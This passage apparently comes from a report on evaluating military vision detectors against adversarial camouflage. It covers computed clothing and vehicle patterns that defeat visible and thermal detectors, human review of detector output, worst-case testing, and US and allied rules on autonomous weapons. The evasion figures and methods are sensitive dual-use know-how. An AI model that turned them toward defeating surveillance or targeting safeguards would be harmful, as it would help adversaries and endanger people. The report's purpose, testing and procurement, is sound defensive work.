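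The most direct physical evidence comes from clothing designed to fool both visible-light and thermal detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divided a shirt and trousers into squares 25 millimetres wide. They used a program to choose which squares to print in colour and which to cover with aluminium film, whose low emissivity makes it stand out in thermal pictures. Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 metres from a phone and a thermal camera, which took 5,220 pairs of pictures.

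The team attacked three fused detectors. One combines the pictures, another the features learned from them, and the third the finished predictions. The team also attacked a separate YOLOv11 detector for each camera. The figures are the shares of people missed at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

| Clothing | Fused pictures | Fused features | Fused predictions | Visible only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
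| Ordinary | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Computed pattern | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so the computation accounted for nearly all of the increase. The fused detectors missed more people than the separate ones even in ordinary clothes, but they were different models, so this doesn't show that fusion caused the extra misses.

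If a detection by either of the two separate detectors counts, the pair would miss 39% of people in the computed clothing, assuming their misses were independent. Without that assumption, the combined miss rate must lie between 26% and 61%, because the detectors individually miss 61.2% and 64.4% of people, so both must miss at least 25.6%. For people in ordinary clothes, the combined miss rate would be about 1% if misses were independent. A second camera can therefore lose most of its value when an opponent designs clothing to defeat both.

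That opponent had full access to the detectors. In simulation, clothes computed to fool any one of the fused detectors fooled the YOLOv11 pair no more than 1% of the time. Clothes computed to fool all the designs together did much better, and four detectors that the program had not used missed 76 to 99% of the people wearing them. Eight software defences, including several of those compared earlier, left the success rate at 70% or more. These results support the recommendation in the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) to measure robustness on the combined sensors.

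### Patterns that look natural to people

A bold computed pattern may fool a detector but attract a person's attention, and patch-finding software may also detect it. Some recent methods are therefore designed to keep the pattern natural. The image-editing method mentioned at the start gives a vehicle the style of either its immediate surroundings or something common in that type of scene, such as grass in the countryside. The second option is more practical for a vehicle that moves.

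Blending in accounts for part of the effect on the detector. On everyday photographs, blending in alone lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 86% to 65 or 67%, and adding the computed attack lowered it further, to 15 or 17%.

The researchers tested the result on people by showing them a photograph with a box around the vehicle, followed by three edited versions, one made with the new method and two with older methods. Participants chose the version that best matched the surroundings or a reference object; they did not have to find anything. They preferred the new method in 53% of cases when it copied the surroundings and in 85% when it copied a typical object. A method no better than the others would have scored about 33%.

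In a second study, participants compared vehicles from the full method and two weakened versions of it, and chose the full method's as the most natural-looking in 71% of cases for aerial pictures and 95% for everyday ones. Both studies measure how well a vehicle fits a scene once someone has pointed it out. Neither measures how many people would miss it in a search, or whether it is harder to find than the same vehicle in ordinary green paint.

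The physical evidence is also thin. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* describes projecting 15 edited pictures onto small 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. The detector missed all 15 vehicles, but its confidence thresholds were 0.95 for aerial pictures and 0.81 for the others. Some vehicles scored above 0.5 or close to it, so a system with an ordinary threshold might have found them.

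In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program to design clothing for people watched by drones. The program lowers the detector's scores while favouring common military colours and moderate contrast. The team printed the clothes and used a drone to film a person wearing them, but they tested how natural the clothes looked only with a formula for colour similarity. The similarity score was 75% with the part of the program that favours natural colours and 64% without it.

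The abstract of Yan and colleagues' paper mentions "reducing human detection rates", which could mean detection by people or detection of people by software. They report no test with human observers, so their evidence supports only the second reading. To support the first, they would need a test in which people search scenes for someone wearing the computed clothing, ordinary camouflage or plain clothes, with no one present in some of the scenes.

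### Searching and approving

Such a search test matters only if people in the field look through the imagery for vehicles themselves, rather than just checking the boxes a detector has already drawn. Brave1's statement that a human authorises every strike doesn't establish whether a human also searches the imagery.

Suppose the detector finds 83 of 100 trucks and also draws 100 false boxes. A reviewer who correctly accepts 95% of the real trucks and rejects 90% of the false boxes passes on about 79 trucks and 10 false boxes. The review removes most of the false boxes but raises the number of missed trucks from 17 to 21, and even a perfect reviewer could not bring that number below 17.

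A second person who searches all the pictures without seeing the boxes can find some of those 17 trucks. If that person finds 70% of them, about five remain. How many they find depends on why the detector missed the trucks. A person may spot nearly all of the trucks that have bold stripes and are in open country, but may also miss those hidden by trees or a natural-looking pattern. TNO compared a detector with six observers and found both broad agreement and cases where only the detector failed. A tester should therefore measure human performance on the trucks the detector misses, because an average over all trucks includes many easy ones.

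Searching all 10,000 tiles would take nearly 28 hours, so it is more realistic to search the places where vehicles are most likely, such as roads, farmyards and the edges of woods. If these make up 5% of the tiles, one person needs about 83 minutes to search them, although the opponent can avoid this search by parking elsewhere.

Switching to a general vision-language model may not solve the problem. In the image-editing study, such models recognised that a vehicle was present in 96% of the unedited aerial pictures but only about 11% of the edited ones, even though the attack targeted other detectors. Before relying on such a model as a second opinion, a buyer should test it on vehicles that the main detector missed.

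An operator who has learned to trust the detector's boxes on the screen may search the rest of the picture less carefully. In the example, if the operator therefore finds only 40% of the trucks the detector missed, rather than 70%, about ten trucks remain undetected instead of five. Over-reliance can also lead a reviewer to accept false boxes too readily.

A tester can check whether a detector's boxes lead operators to overlook trucks that the detector missed. Two similar groups of operators get the same pictures and the same time limit, but only one group sees the boxes. The pictures should include trucks that the detector missed, and the operators shouldn't know how many. If one group finds 70% of those trucks and the other 50%, about 93 independent looks per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the boxes reduce the number found, the system can hide the boxes until the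 operator has finished a first search.

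## Deciding where a vision system can be relied on

Tests measure the system's miss rate and false-alarm rate under each condition. Someone then has to decide which jobs the system may do, where, and for how long. The decision depends largely on which conditions an opponent can create and how serious the consequences of each kind of error would be.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose a detector misses 4% of plain vehicles and 17% of painted ones, roughly as YOLOv5 did with the bare and the wrapped Peugeot. If a share s of the vehicles have paint, the overall miss rate is

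4% + 13% × s

That gives 5.3% if a tenth of the trucks are painted and 14.4% if four fifths are, with the same detector. The opponent decides how many trucks to paint, so a supplier who tested on last spring's footage could honestly report 5%, and that figure could be badly wrong by summer.

A vision system's average accuracy in past conditions is a reasonable forecast only when nobody chooses the conditions. An opponent can partly choose even the weather and light, since a driver can wait for fog or set off after dark. The system's accuracy in the worst conditions the opponent can easily create is therefore a better guide than its average.

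The test should consider how much hiding a vehicle would burden the opponent, because every camera misses a truck in a closed barn, and no system would pass if that counted. A truck can't make deliveries while hidden in a barn, but it can after being painted. A tester can list the ways to hide a vehicle, estimate the money, time and deliveries the opponent would lose with each, and look for the highest miss rate among the methods the opponent could sustain for most of its vehicles.

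This can change which detector a buyer should choose. Suppose detector A has the miss rates above, while detector B misses 8% of plain vehicles and 11% of painted ones.

| Share of vehicles painted | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 80% | 14.4% | 10.4% |
| 100% | 17.0% | 11.0% |

System A is better on past footage with few painted trucks, but System B is better when more than 40% of the trucks are painted. System B also gives the opponent less reason to paint trucks, because paint raises its miss rate by only 3 percentage points.

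A poor result in the worst condition doesn't always rule a system out. Missing 17% of painted trucks may be acceptable if the alternative is an analyst who has time to search only a twentieth of the pictures. The buyer should compare the system and the analyst in the same condition.

### What errors cost in each use

The earlier rule was to keep a box when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. λ depends on what happens after the detector reports something.

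When the detector only flags objects for an analyst to check, a false alarm takes perhaps ten seconds to dismiss, while a missed truck may never get a second look. A user who would accept 99 false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every detection with at least a 1% chance of being real, as long as the analyst can keep up. The most important evidence to request is the miss rate before human review, measured in the worst condition the opponent can cheaply create.

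Different errors arise when a system follows a target that a person has already chosen. The system can lose the target, or it can jump to another vehicle and treat that vehicle as the approved one. A miss rate measured on single pictures doesn't capture either error. If a tracker jumps once in every 200 minutes of tracking in traffic, it will jump on about 1% of two-minute flights. Testers should count losses and jumps separately, and should include junctions, overtaking and bridges, where jumps are most likely. If the system loses the target, it should require the operator's approval before following a replacement.

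When a system selects targets without human involvement, mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one can kill people. A user who would rather miss 99 military trucks than attack one civilian truck needs at least a 99% probability that each target is military. This ratio helps set a threshold, but it doesn't determine whether an attack is lawful.

That level of certainty is hard to reach on a shared road. Suppose 5 of every 100 trucks are military, and the detector correctly labels 90% of these but also labels 1% of the civilian trucks as military. For every 100 trucks that pass, it reports an average of 4.5 military trucks and 0.95 civilian ones as military, so about 17% of its reports are wrong. An analyst could manage that error rate. Reducing it to 1% would require a detector that mislabels only about one civilian truck in 2,100. To support that claim at the usual 95% confidence level,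 a tester would need to run the detector on some 6,300 independent civilian trucks with no errors.

A high threshold also makes paint more effective. For example, the wrapped Peugeot's score fell from 0.90 to 0.74, which is still well above the trial's threshold but would be below a threshold of 0.80. A test at the threshold used for cueing therefore understates how many painted vehicles the same detector would miss at the higher threshold used for selecting targets.

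Approval for one use shouldn't carry over to another, though armies may be tempted to let it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates actions, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, a detector tuned to report anything suspicious would be the wrong one to use.

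### What the American rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give "sufficient confidence" that they work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing only with plain green trucks would be hard to reconcile with that wording. In notes published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre points out that the previous version of the directive said "ensure" instead of "provide sufficient confidence", and he calls the new requirement softer.

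The directive distinguishes weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, show them to the operator and steer itself to the chosen one. Because this definition depends partly on intention, two weapons with the same detector could fall into different categories. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

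Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. They need a new review if changes to their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take them outside the earlier approval. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt from review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

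The directive has two gaps that matter to a buyer of a search system. It doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it excludes a reconnaissance drone that only shows boxes to an analyst. It also focuses mainly on preventing "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Failing to find a truck may count as a failure under its broad definition, but the directive sets no maximum miss rate. It makes officials responsible for developing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but states none itself. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. The Department of Defense has a separate manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that covers running tests, analysing them and reporting the results.

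The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, which matters when paint schemes change. If the weapon needs senior approval, officials must verify that this has been demonstrated before the weapon enters service. The directive sets no time limit for reprogramming, but the six months that Schuyler Moore complained of would probably be too long.

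The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the rules may already have changed. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, though some may be classified. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is a demanding definition for a detector, and a buyer could reasonably ask a supplier for results that meet it.

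*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, of projects that included counter-camouflage and target recognition. According to KJZZ's version of the story, the office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an army may not learn that its opponent has changed its camouflage.

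### Test programmes and rules elsewhere

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which it revised in 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A pattern on a truck is an evasion attack, because it changes the input to a trained model. Tampering with training data is a poisoning attack. The taxonomy gives a buyer and a supplier common terms for describing the opponent assumed in a test, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

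The Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a programme called GARD from about 2020 to 2024 to develop defences against adversarial attacks. The programme also produced Armory, free software for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, which makes simulated tests easier to repeat.

DARPA's current programme, SABER, tests whole military systems. According to *SABER*, researchers have usually tested attacks in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, and the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the opponent, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

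In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian sets out a schedule of about two years, with four months of planning followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and nine with drones. He argues that testers have concentrated too much on the model and that an opponent can also attack the sensors, data links or surroundings. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer that runs the model counts as a valid attack, and that the programme covers models such as detectors, not language models. SABER's results would probably be the best available evidence on how much camouflage matters in practice, but the programme page doesn't give any yet.

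European rules also leave much of the detail to the buyer. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to have suitable protection against adversarial examples, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's. The British Ministry of Defence has had a directive on dependable AI since 2024. None of these sets a maximum miss rate for detectors of camouflaged vehicles.

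### The Belgian review of camouflage tests

Researchers who design camouflage, like people who buy detectors, need to know where a vision system can be relied on, but their goal is to defeat it. *Evaluation Techniques for Modern Military Camouflage* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) reviews how armies and researchers have evaluated camouflage, from naturalistic patterns to designs that account for AI and drones. It concludes that evaluation methods need to cover both human observers and AI. That fits the Dutch results described earlier, in which a detector often missed a man at close range whom people found easily.

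The review considers measures specific to one setting and measures that apply across settings. Deciding where to use a system requires the first kind. A commander on forest roads, for example, can use a measure such as "misses 12% of trucks 20 pixels long on forest roads in October", while a single score for all terrain is mainly useful for comparing products.

The review is part of a Belgian project to develop camouflage that resists AI. The Royal Military Academy's *AI-Resistant Camouflage* page shows why the project began. When Belgium presented its new camouflage clothing in April 2022, a YOLOv5 detector found the soldiers in a photograph of the event with about the same confidence as the "MoD", presumably the defence minister. This shows that clothing designed to hide people from other people may offer no protection from a detector in plain view, though one photograph from a presentation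 doesn't show how the clothing performs in a wood. The project runs until 2027, with field tests planned in varying light, followed by work on moving targets and thermal cameras.

### What a usable test report contains

The core of a report is a table with one row for each condition, including untested ones. This invented example is for a drone that searches supply roads. It treats encounters as independent and counts a truck as missed if the detector never reports it during the encounter.

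| Condition | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green, daylight | 400 | 16 | 4% | 2 to 6% |
| Patterns new to the developers, daylight | 200 | 34 | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| Plain green, dusk | 20 | 3 | 15% | 3 to 38% |
| Pattern computed with full access to the system | 100 | 45 | 45% | 35 to 55% |
| Snow | 0 | not tested | unknown | unknown |

Suppose the commander decided before the test that the drone may miss at most 25% of trucks. The drone passes in daylight against plain trucks and new patterns, because even the upper ends of those ranges are below 25%. It doesn't pass at dusk. Its measured miss rate there is lower than for the new patterns, but with only 20 encounters, the true rate could be as high as 38%. It fails against the computed pattern. The commander could therefore use it in daylight without snow, as long as there is no reason to think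 the opponent has obtained the system.

The rest of the report should allow someone else to judge whether these rows apply to the planned use:

- the model version, confidence threshold, camera, lens and onboard computer
- the region, dates, viewing angles and vehicle lengths in pixels
- who designed the patterns, how much time they had and what access they had to the system
- the number of false reports, with the number and location of the empty scenes
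- the number of civilian vehicles by type, and how many of them the detector labelled as military
- how long the developers took to retrain the system on a new pattern and check the result
- the conditions that the test left out, in plain words on the first page

A supplier may prefer to keep the results for computed patterns secret because they could help an opponent. That is a fair reason to restrict who can read them, but the person who decides on the system's use still needs to see them.

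### When to test again

A report should also list the events that would make it invalid. The most urgent is the appearance of a new camouflage pattern on the road, and a small test can quickly show whether the pattern affects the detector. Suppose the detector normally misses 4% of trucks. The tester shows it 20 independent examples of trucks with the new pattern and suspends use of the detector if it misses three or more. If the pattern has no effect, the chance of suspending the detector needlessly is only about 4%. If the pattern raises the miss rate to 25%, the tester has about a 91% chance of catching the problem. Detecting a smaller rise as reliably would take more examples.

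Testers should repeat the whole test on stored pictures whenever the model changes, because retraining can improve results on striped trucks and worsen them on plain ones. This may take only hours, but computed patterns need more work because the tester has to compute new ones against the new version. A new camera, lens or flying height changes how vehicles appear, so the old pictures may no longer be suitable. A new season changes the leaves, shadows and snow, and moving to another region can also change the civilian traffic. The loss of a drone over enemy territory should also trigger a review.

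Official rules for repeating a safety review may not cover changes made by the opponent. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on weapons that defend against drones. The memo bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk". This avoids duplicate work, and commanders are also told to weigh the risk of delay. But new paint on enemy drones, which some Russian drones reportedly already have, changes neither the defender's system nor its use. A contract for a vision system should state that a change by the opponent is grounds for a new review.

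The detector's own reports are a poor way to notice such a change, because a missed truck leaves no record. Suppose half the trucks on a road carry a pattern, and the detector finds only 10% of those trucks but 96% of the plain ones. Patterned trucks then make up only about 9% of its reports, so the pattern looks rare and unimportant. To find out how common it is, people need to search a random sample of the pictures without seeing the detector's boxes, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use.
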